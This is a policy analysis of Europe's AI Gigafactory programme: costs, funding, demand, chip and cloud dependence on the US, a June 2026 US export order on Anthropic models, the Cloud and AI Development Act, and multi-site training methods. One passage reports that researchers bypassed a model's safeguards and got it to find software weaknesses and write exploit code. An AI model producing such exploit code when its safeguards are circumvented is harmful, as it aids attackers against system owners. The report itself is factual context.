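A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs about 210 MW of IT power. The table estimates the cost of such a site using Epoch AI's prices, the equipment lifetimes from the electricity comparison, and power at $140 per megawatt-hour.

| Item | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | $5.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
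| Land, buildings and electrical works | $2.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $8.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

The up-front total is about €7 billion. Interest and staff would raise the yearly cost further.

A site with 100,000 H100e, the minimum for the larger type of Gigafactory, is much cheaper. It needs about 40,000 GB200s and would cost around €2.7 billion, but EuroHPC expects each Gigafactory to cost at least €4 to 5 billion. EuroHPC's power requirement probably explains the difference, because 120 MW costs about €4 billion at Epoch AI's prices and 150 MW about €5 billion. EuroHPC's estimate therefore fits a site that uses all its required power better than one that has only the minimum number of chips.

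One large Gigafactory can receive at most €1 billion from the EU and, if governments match it exactly, another €1 billion in national money. If that €2 billion covers 34% of the equipment bill, the full bill is about €5.9 billion, enough for roughly 124,000 GB200s. Public funding could therefore support a site slightly larger than the one in the table. But the money arrives only after a site opens, so the consortium has to raise the €7 billion first.

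### How the money spreads the sites

In 2025 the European Commission planned five Gigafactories with at least 100,000 H100e each, according to *Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The Commission had expected four or five bidders, but 77 projects came in, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, recalled in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The tender now provides for up to seven sites, four of which need only 75,000 H100e. If all seven are built, the planned minimum total rises from 500,000 to 600,000 H100e, while the average minimum per site falls by 14%.

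EuroHPC JU expects the Gigafactories to be in at least seven member states. Since there would be at most seven sites, no country could host two of its own. Some sites may cross borders, as the one in the Nordic and Baltic bid would.

National co-funding has the same effect. A government that has to match the EU's money has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of euros on a site in another country, so each one backs a bid at home or a joint bid with a neighbour. The timetable then depends on every budget procedure, and Virkkunen called the latest delay "very regrettable".

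At Epoch AI's prices, the whole €30 billion would pay for a single campus of GB200s with about 900 MW of IT power and 1.1 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI's campus at Abilene has now. If the money were split equally among seven sites, each would have about 156,000 H100e. A developer with sole use of one site would need about 160 days for a training run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size, assuming that the original took 100 days. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be far bigger than Astra's by the time the sites open.

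Spreading capacity across several sites has practical as well as political advantages. Few places in Europe could connect a 900 MW campus this decade, but several could connect a 130 MW one. A fault or local power shortage would affect only one site. TelecomTV reports that the Nordic and Baltic consortium wants to divide its capacity among four countries partly for this reason and partly to draw on several sources of low-carbon electricity. A site of 20,000 chips is large enough for companies and public bodies that run finished models or adapt them to their own data.

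The argument for concentration rests mainly on pre-training, the first and longest stage of making a model, in which it learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Sieker explains that the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts the model according to feedback, can take as much computing but can probably run at several sites. So can inference for models that reason at length. Spreading computing across sites therefore most hinders the training of frontier models, which the Commission gave as a main purpose of the Gigafactories.

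### Whether Europe has enough users

Sieker doubts that Europe has the customers for that task. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each. American companies made 28 of them, Chinese companies made six, and Mistral, the only European developer on the list, made two. In the United States, a frontier developer typically agrees to take most of a new cluster or builds its own. A European Gigafactory looking for a similar agreement could approach only Mistral.

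Sieker recommends serving many smaller customers instead, such as start-ups, manufacturers and universities. These customers can already rent bare chips from private cloud companies, so the operator would also have to help new users get started, maintain their software and provide continuing support. Sieker also wants bidders to state how much computing their customers have committed to use.

He thinks the shortage of chips is only one reason for Europe's weak position. In 2022, 57% of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States, and 16% worked in the United Kingdom, France and Germany combined. Developers in the United States and China can also train on text from the web more freely than those in Europe. A new cluster would not solve either problem.

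Some prospective bidders share these doubts. According to Fakti.bg, they told the outlet Reporter that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to having to split capacity equally between training and inference, because they estimate current demand at about 30% training and 70% inference. They are negotiating over public money, so they have a reason to stress the risks.

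A site with idle chips has to charge more for the hours it sells. The 100,000-chip site costs $1.6 billion a year, or about $1.80 per chip-hour if customers use it constantly. At 40% use, in the middle of the range that interface expects for Gigafactories, each chip-hour sold has to bring in about $4.50 to cover that cost. A private competitor with full data centres can charge much less.

Supporters of more capacity answer that computing is scarce. AI Frontiers cites Anthropic, which tightened its limits for paying users at peak hours in March 2026 and two months later began renting capacity from a direct competitor. Companies that need chips this badly might well use chips located in Europe. The Commission also argues that public purchases will reduce the risk for the first investors.

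Companies' decisions in Europe partly support each side. Deutsche Telekom's fully booked cluster in Munich shows that industrial customers exist, but it opened with only a tenth as many chips as the site in the table. Microsoft is taking much more capacity at Sines in Portugal. But OpenAI's paused British project suggests that even a company short of chips will hold off if building costs too much.

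Mistral is spending €1.2 billion on its Swedish cluster. At Epoch AI's prices, that pays for about 17,000 GB200s and their buildings, a sixth of the 100,000-chip site. Mistral's planned French campus could be much larger. By building its own clusters, Mistral reduces its need for a Gigafactory, and it is the customer that would fill one most easily.

Europe probably has enough demand for inference and for work by medium-sized users, and American companies would take more capacity if they could get power and permits. European developers' demand for frontier training looks too small to fill even two Gigafactories. If American companies filled them instead, the sites would be profitable but would do less for Europe's independence, even with the tender's rules on EU control and public use.

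### American chips and cloud companies

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that a Gigafactory under European control would still run on American hardware. The tender lets consortia buy from Europe or "likeminded countries", but no European company makes a chip that competes with Nvidia's for training large models.

To secure supplies, the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The letters follow a trade deal between the EU and the United States and are meant to give the consortia "seamless access" to hardware. At most, they commit the companies, while the US government decides which chips need an export licence and can forbid their delivery.

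American export policy has already divided Europe once. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. Most of western Europe was in the first tier and much of eastern Europe in the second, so a Gigafactory in Poland could have faced limits that one in France would not have. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, which removed the division but, as The Future Society notes, left American officials to settle access through separate deals and individual licences.

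Europe depends just as heavily on American companies for cloud computing. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

Some of these forms of dependence could cause harm faster than others. Chips already in a European data centre would keep running after an export ban, though their owner could not replace them or add more. A customer who rents American capacity, or uses an American model over the internet, can lose access within hours.

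### The order of June 2026

That happened to users of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
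| 12 June | The US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's access, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter containing the order. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

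Anthropic also cut off Americans' access to the public model for 19 days. The order did not require this, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also treated a user in Paris like one in Beijing, so accounts that describe the episode as a ban on Europeans are misleading. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models, including some of its competitors', could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Press reports that officials feared access by a group linked to China rest on anonymous sources.

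Lutnick lifted the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for pre-release testing.

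Lawyers considered the order significant despite its short life. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Earlier rules covered chips, source code or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

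Lifting the controls did not settle that legal question, so the department could try the same method again. It also has other means of influence. On 26 June, another American developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman, said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission saw the episode as another sign that Europe needs more technological independence. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued instead that Europe was better off without such models because of their cybersecurity risks.

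AI Frontiers expected little economic harm in the short term, because European users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to openly available models. It correctly predicted that access would return. It considered defence against cyberattacks a greater concern, because users there need the strongest models. The EU had already waited about two months longer than American organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model.

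AI Frontiers concludes that Europe should build data centres quickly and host American developers in them. A company that relies on European sites and customers would have a strong interest in keeping Europe supplied, and the US government would lose more by cutting Europe off. The article gives the example of Nvidia, which won permission to sell some chips to China because the Chinese market mattered so much.

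The June order gives this argument limited support. Fable 5 belongs to an American company, and the order covered foreign users wherever the servers were, so a European data centre running Fable 5 would have lost the model on the same day. The known conditions for lifting the controls concerned security in the United States, not Europe. Some reports attribute the change to industry criticism and fear of foreign competitors, which is at least compatible with the idea that commercial costs restrain Washington. But Europe hosted too little American capacity in June for the episode to show what a much larger amount would achieve.

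The June order would not have affected a European model running on chips already in Europe, or an openly available model that European users had already downloaded. Both need chips that European users control, so the order is a better argument for capacity under European control than for hosting as much capacity as possible.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission had proposed its main response, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Act is meant to triple data-centre capacity and reduce the EU's reliance on foreign cloud companies.

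To speed up building, each member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one acceleration zone within six months of the law entering into force. The state would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a single baseline permit. Developers would need further permits only for matters the baseline does not cover, and the 12-month limit for granting them would start when the developer submitted a complete application.

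States would have to consider grid capacity when choosing a zone and prefer former industrial land to open countryside. They would also have to stop developers from reserving space speculatively, as has happened in the grid queues. Outside the zones, the Commission could designate "strategic projects", which would get permits within 18 months, according to Arthur Cox. A project would have to meet two of five criteria, such as supporting public services or using chips designed or made in the EU.

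The European Commission considered running the faster procedures at EU level but left them to member states. It argues in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) that national implementation best balances costs and benefits and fits the principle that the EU should act only where states cannot do so well enough themselves. Developers will therefore still deal with a different authority in each country, under common deadlines.

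The Act also aims for "balanced geographic deployment" of computing capacity across member states, and one criterion for a strategic project is that it serves an area short of computing power. A separate provision would support frontier AI projects with public computing time, but only if at least three member states take part and pool their resources. The EU would at least match their contribution, as far as its own share of EuroHPC time allows. By comparison, Anthropic needed only a contract with xAI to get computing capacity.

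Another part of the Act sets four levels of independence for cloud services sold to public bodies. The first requires the provider to process and store data in the EU. The third requires EU ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries, and the fourth rules out any foreign interference. According to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, the Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need the fourth level.

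A country's companies can qualify for an exception at the third level only if its government can neither force them to disrupt their service nor block the supply of advanced technology. The June order did something very close to that, so the United States would probably struggle to meet the condition. American companies could keep building data centres in Europe, but they would lose some public customers to European providers. The Act also bears on the demand dispute, because government contracts could help fill clusters that frontier developers do not need.

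The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU organisations favour the proposal, while those that consider it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. The German software company Nextcloud thinks the proposal is too weak and wants the rules to cover private companies, according to Euronews (2026). The Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act have moved partly in that direction with a draft report that would have companies in critical sectors, such as energy and transport, assess whether their most important activities need a higher level of independence.

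The negotiators presented the draft report in November, but it is not yet the Parliament's position. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives provisional dates of mid-March 2027 for a committee vote and April for a vote of the full Parliament. The Parliament must then agree a text with the member states' governments. Mondaq reports a target of late 2027 for adoption, and Arthur Cox expects 2027 or 2028, perhaps later.

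Even if the Act took effect at the earlier date, the end of 2027, states would have until mid-2028 to designate their zones. A developer that applied immediately could wait until mid-2029 for its permits, then need one to two years to build, finishing between mid-2030 and mid-2031. Most of the capacity that Europe will have in 2030 therefore has to get its permits under existing national procedures.

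### Local opposition

Faster permits also change when residents can object. Under the Act, most of the assessment would happen when a state creates a zone, possibly before anyone knows which company will build there or how large its data centre will be. Once the state has issued the baseline permit, residents would have fewer decisions to contest.

The Parliament's negotiators want authorities to inform communities before choosing a zone, and want those communities to benefit directly. *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, from the British technology industry association techUK, lists a greater role for public acceptance among the draft's main changes. The Commission's text goes less far, allowing the offices that assist developers to inform the public as well, to make projects more acceptable. Earlier consultation would add work at the start but could save time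 later, because the 12-month limit binds the authorities and a lawsuit by neighbours could still delay a project.

American developers also face political opposition, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists with grid capacity and permitting rules among the tightening constraints in the United States. If American communities reject more projects, some of that investment could move to Europe, provided European communities are more willing to accept it.

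## How one model can be trained at several sites

A developer that can't get enough power or chips at one site can split a training run across several, which is called distributed training. The ordinary training method works over long distances if fast enough fibre connects the sites. Newer methods need far less bandwidth, but developers have mostly tried them on small models. Distributed training adds no chips, as Andersson Lipcsey and Negele point out, but it can let chips at different sites work on the same model.

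### The exchange at every step

Synchronous training, the ordinary method, works across several sites much as it does inside one cluster. Each site holds an identical copy of the model and uses its share of the text to calculate gradients, one correction for each parameter. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same result before the next step. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, the method relies on a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. All three conditions are harder to meet when the sites are far apart.

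Inside each site, the chips also divide up the model, which produces much heavier traffic. Most frontier models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each one. Different chips hold different experts, so at every layer the chips must send each token to the right experts and collect the results. NVIDIA keeps this traffic inside a rack, where each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. Gradients need to travel only once a step, so developers usually divide the text among distant sites and keep each copy of the model in one place.

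### How long one exchange takes

A model with a trillion parameters has a trillion gradients, which take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at 16 bits each. The sites can pass them around a ring, so that each link carries about one full set in each direction. One exchange then takes 16 trillion bits divided by the speed of the link.

| Link | Speed | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits per second | 3 days |
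| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) | 27 minutes |
| One channel of an optical fibre | 800 Gbps | 20 seconds |
| One pair of fibres with 64 channels | 51 terabits per second (Tbps) | 0.31 seconds |
| MAREA, a transatlantic cable | 200 Tbps | 0.08 seconds |

Distance adds a delay of about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km, which is small beside even the shortest time in the table.

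If the chips need five seconds to compute each step, they would then wait 27 minutes for the 10 Gbps connection, and a run that takes 100 days on one campus would take 88 years. To keep the wait below 5% of the computing time, the link would need about 64 Tbps, which two pairs of fibres could carry. Developers can shorten the wait further by sending the first gradients while the chips are still calculating the rest.

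### Synchronous training between cities

Google pioneered training one model at several sites. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra, then its most capable model, in several data centres. According to Epoch AI, Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings close together.

In 2025 NVIDIA tested a much longer link by training Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. Each site first combined its own gradients, so that only one set had to cross the long link, and the software sent that set in pieces while the chips kept computing. The two sites together ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips, and utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%. Because the copies of the model stay identical, this method should not make the model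 worse. But the test used only about 3% as many GPUs as were used for GPT-6 Astra, and its results may not hold for twenty sites.

Microsoft is building for a much larger scale. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance network that joins its Fairwater campuses, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents the campuses as sites that work together on one training job. Both describe the network's purpose, so they are weaker evidence than NVIDIA's measurements.

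Google introduced a network called Virgo in 2026 for AI work that outgrows a single data centre, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link distant clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. In the same article, researchers at Ohio State University warn that chips are improving faster than the connections between them. If so, training steps will become shorter and leave less time to exchange data.

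### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run

Epoch AI calculated whether synchronous training could work with 10 GW of power spread over 23 hypothetical data centres in the eastern United States. Each would sit beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fibre ring would connect them. Together they would hold 3.7 million GB200 chips, or about 9.3 million H100e. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is a hundred times the total training compute of Grok 4 and about forty times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

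The study assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Larger batches make the training steps fewer and longer, which leaves more time for exchanges between sites, but above a certain size, adding text hardly improves the gradients. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI puts this limit at 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would have about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each.

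At 16 bits each, the gradients come to about 1.15 million gigabits. Epoch AI assumes links of 6,000 Tbps, thirty times the capacity of MAREA. Sending the gradients would take about 190 milliseconds, and the distance would add 24 milliseconds. Even if the chips were idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus.

The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. Burying the cable accounts for almost 90% of the fibre cost, so a developer would save little by installing a much slower link on the same route.

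The result is sensitive to the batch size, which nobody has tested at this scale. If the largest useful batch were half as large, each step would last 2.4 seconds, and the same links would lengthen the run by 9% instead of less than 5%. Doubling the bandwidth would bring the delay back to about 5%.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure, and a developer with many sites must deal with many permitting authorities. A future training method might also need more communication than links between distant sites can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to spread their runs widely only above about 10 GW, more than four times the size of the largest American campus in its November list.

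### Training with fewer exchanges

A developer without fast fibre can have the sites exchange results less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method on which much of the later work builds. They worked at Google DeepMind, and the name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round has five steps:

1. Every site starts from the same shared model.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
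3. Each site subtracts its new copy from the starting model to find how far its parameters have moved.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, which goes back to every site.

An optimiser is the rule that turns corrections into changes to the parameters. Each site uses an ordinary one during its local steps. The outer optimiser of Douillard and colleagues is Nesterov momentum, which can be written as:

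Δ = average over all sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round, θ_site is one site's copy at the end of it, and θ_new is the updated shared model. The running total v records past movements, μ sets how much of it carries over to the next round, and η sets the size of the update. With μ at 0 and η at 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies. Momentum moves the model further in directions that have persisted over several rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked better than plain averaging.

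Each exchange is the same size, but the sites make far fewer of them. In the trillion-parameter example, synchronous training sends 16 trillion bits every five seconds, an average of 3.2 Tbps. With 500 local steps between exchanges, the average falls to 6.4 Gbps. A 10 Gbps connection could carry that. However, if the sites stopped computing during each exchange, they would compute for 42 minutes and then wait 27.

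Fewer exchanges can make the model worse, because the copies drift apart and averaging them cancels some of what each has learned. The effect was small in the original experiments, which used eight groups of chips and models of up to 400 million parameters. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. With 500 steps between exchanges, the method reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same amount of computation.

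Those results are now dated, and the models were thousands of times smaller than a trillion parameters. In 2024, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann reproduced the method in *OpenDiLoCo* with machines in four countries on two continents, but concluded that it suits only some situations. The company Prime Intellect then used it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. The machines typically trained for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so they were waiting about 16% of the time.

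### Sending less in each exchange

Sites can also compress what they send. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes two main ways. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, such as the largest changes. Both lose information, so each site usually records what it left out and adds that to a later exchange.

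Sending a quarter of the numbers at 4 bits each would shrink the 2 terabytes in the example to about 125 gigabytes, plus some data to record which numbers the site chose. The 125 gigabytes would take about 100 seconds to send at 10 Gbps, or 4% of the 42 minutes of computing between exchanges. In theory, an ordinary business connection could therefore support training a trillion-parameter model. Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible, but warns that these techniques somewhat reduce quality and that developers have not tested many of them at scale or in combination.

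*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard et al., 2025) removed most of the waiting by splitting the model into fragments and exchanging them one at a time while the chips continued to train. The total traffic stays the same, but the link carries a steady flow instead of a burst at the end of each round. Combined with using 4-bit numbers for the exchanged data, this reduced the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary synchronous training.

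Another group of methods does not require every site to exchange with every other. In "gossip" methods, each site averages its model with a few others, and improvements spread through the network over several rounds. Model quality tends to fall as the number of sites grows. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) limited this loss by having each site send a small part of its model to more partners. Hewa Koneputugodage and nine co-authors (2026) split the averaging into two stages, one that runs in the background during training and one that briefly pauses the sites to bring their copies closer together. Developers can adjust the balance between lost computing time and stable training.

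### Training without waiting for every site

In the original DiLoCo, one slow or broken site can still hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) removes this dependence by adding a coordinating program, the syncer, that runs on ordinary processors.

Each site trains continuously and reports its progress to the syncer. At every step, the syncer collects one of 24 fragments of the model from the sites that are ready, combines their versions, applies the outer update and sends the result back. In most of the experiments it needed only one site to be ready, but it allowed a short grace period for others to join. It ignores a site that has failed until the site returns. When it combines the fragments, it gives each site a weight:

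weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Both numbers are counted from the site's last update of that fragment. A site gets more weight if it has processed more text, or if it has processed the same text in fewer, larger steps.

The team tested the design by simulating 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. Conventional training did useful work only 58% of the time, even with software that lets a run continue without the failed chips. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for one trained conventionally.

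The team also mixed two generations of Google's TPUs, whose speeds differed by up to 18%, and added further random variation. When all eight groups had to wait for one another, they did useful work 84% of the time. Without waiting, the figure rose to 100%, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4. The grace period raised the score to 55.3 without idling the chips. The model had only 2 billion parameters, and Google designed both kinds of chip, which makes them easier to combine than chips from rival companies.

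### What the longest-distance experiments achieved

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links that companies can already get between existing data centres. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) describes a harder test on three public-style supercomputers with different chips, networks and job queues.

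| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 test, 2025, synchronous | 340 billion | 2, about 1,000 km apart | 21-millisecond round trip | 96% of single-site speed |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024, DiLoCo | 10 billion | Many machines | Internet | 16% of time spent on exchanges |
| Google's four-region run, 2026, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2 to 5 Gbps | Over 20 times faster than synchronous training |
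| Three supercomputers, 2026, DiLoCo variant | Small model | 3 | Varied by site | 6% of time spent on exchanges, perplexity 23% higher |

Google's twentyfold gain is measured against synchronous training over the same kind of slow links, where synchronous training performs worst. The supercomputer run continued without losing data as sites left and rejoined, but its perplexity was worse than that of a model trained at a single site (34.7 against 28.2). *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) therefore describes the present value of such training as "operational rather than competitive", since it lets researchers combine small allocations of computing time.

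### What remains unproven at frontier scale

The low-communication runs are still much smaller than frontier runs. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 took roughly 8,000 times as much. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest low-communication runs was growing about twentyfold a year, but did not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

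Nobody knows how much computation a frontier developer would lose by adding sites. Epoch AI calculates from the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo reduces a model's quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty grew at the same rate, the factor would be about 1.3 for four sites, 1.8 for 23 and 6 for 10,000.

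Decoupled DiLoCo found no clear loss in test scores with eight groups, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. It also reports that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, which would help frontier developers. However, test scores are a coarse measure, and a moderate loss of efficiency could be hard to see in them. On one reading test, the conventionally trained 5-billion-parameter model scored between 76.8 and 78.7, depending on the simulated failure rate.

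With a penalty of 1.5, eight sites with 100,000 H100e each would do the work of about 530,000 H100e in one place. At the prices in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt study, the eight sites would cost about $21 billion, so the lost third would be worth about $7 billion. Epoch AI's whole 4,800 km network would cost $410 million. A company that owns several large sites should lay fast fibre and train synchronously if it can get permission to dig. Low-communication methods make more sense for developers that rent capacity for a short time or can't get such links.

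Methods for handling failures and mixed hardware also need testing at larger scale. Google simulated millions of chips but used only thousands of real ones. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which small participants split one copy of a model between them, while better-equipped ones each hold a whole copy. It worked with a modest loss in model quality, but only on models of up to a billion parameters.

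### Why reinforcement learning and inference spread more easily

Pre-training is the hardest stage to spread across sites, because every site has to keep its copy of the model in sync with the others. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which separate sites can do because each attempt is independent of the others, like a customer's request.

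The sites that generate attempts only need to send back text. Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each take up about 400 megabytes at 4 bytes per token, 1/5,000 the size of one gradient exchange for a trillion-parameter model. These sites also need the updated model periodically, but Epoch AI explains that they can work with a version two to five steps old. If each step took ten minutes, a 2-terabyte update sent over a 10 Gbps link would arrive about three steps late, within that range.

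Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, improving an existing model of 32 billion parameters with attempts generated on more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. The updates still had to run on closely linked chips, so a developer still needs a central cluster.

Once each site has a copy of the model, the sites can run inference and generate synthetic data (text for training other models) without exchanging anything. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10 GW cluster to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and treats its pure pre-training run as a worst case. Microsoft designed the network between its Fairwater sites so that it can move pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to whichever site has free chips.

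## What pooling Europe's chips would achieve

If one developer could use all 123,000 H100e that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count in Europe, it could complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is a little more than Grok 4 took in 2025 and about half of what GPT-6 Astra probably took in 2026. In practice, owners would release only some of their chips, and splitting the run among sites would waste part of the work. A realistic pooled run today would be no bigger than one the German supercomputer JUPITER could do alone.

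### The whole stock on one model

Pooling adds two factors to the formula for the size of a training run:

pooled FLOP = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilisation × seconds × share released × efficiency

The share released is the fraction of chips that owners take off other work. The efficiency is the fraction of the computation that still improves the model when several sites split the training run. With both set to 1, at 30% utilisation for 100 days, each H100e contributes 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and Europe's 123,000 H100e contribute 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

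That total assumes 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit the same chips run at half the speed, and the total falls to 3.2 × 10²⁶, well below Grok 4's. A real pool's total would be between the two, because some European machines gain nothing from 8-bit training. Examples are Italy's Leonardo, which has 13,824 chips of the A100's generation according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers*, and Finland's LUMI, whose AMD chips run no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit.

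The table sets the European pool beside known runs and American sites. The figures for chips and sites assume 100 days at 30% utilisation.

| Run or group of chips | FLOP |
|---|---|
| JUPITER alone | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| All 123,000 H100e in Europe, 16-bit | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All 123,000 H100e in Europe, 8-bit | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 1.0 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 alone | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
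| The five largest American sites together | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |

The upper figure for Astra comes from its reported number of chips. The lower figure, almost 10²⁷, appears in Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), a translation of a New York Times article. Other large models of 2026 are probably similar in size. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷.

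At the start of 2026, a pool of all Europe's chips could have beaten the record by about a quarter. By September, it would have needed 160 to 210 days to match Astra. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. If they are the same type as Astra's, they would equal about a million H100e, eight times the European count.

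Chip sales suggest that Europe has several times more than 123,000 H100e, but customers are probably using most of the rest in cloud data centres.

### When a pool beats the biggest cluster

Without pooling, the biggest cluster a developer can get limits the size of its largest run. Pooling raises that limit towards the whole stock of chips, so it helps most where the stock is badly fragmented.

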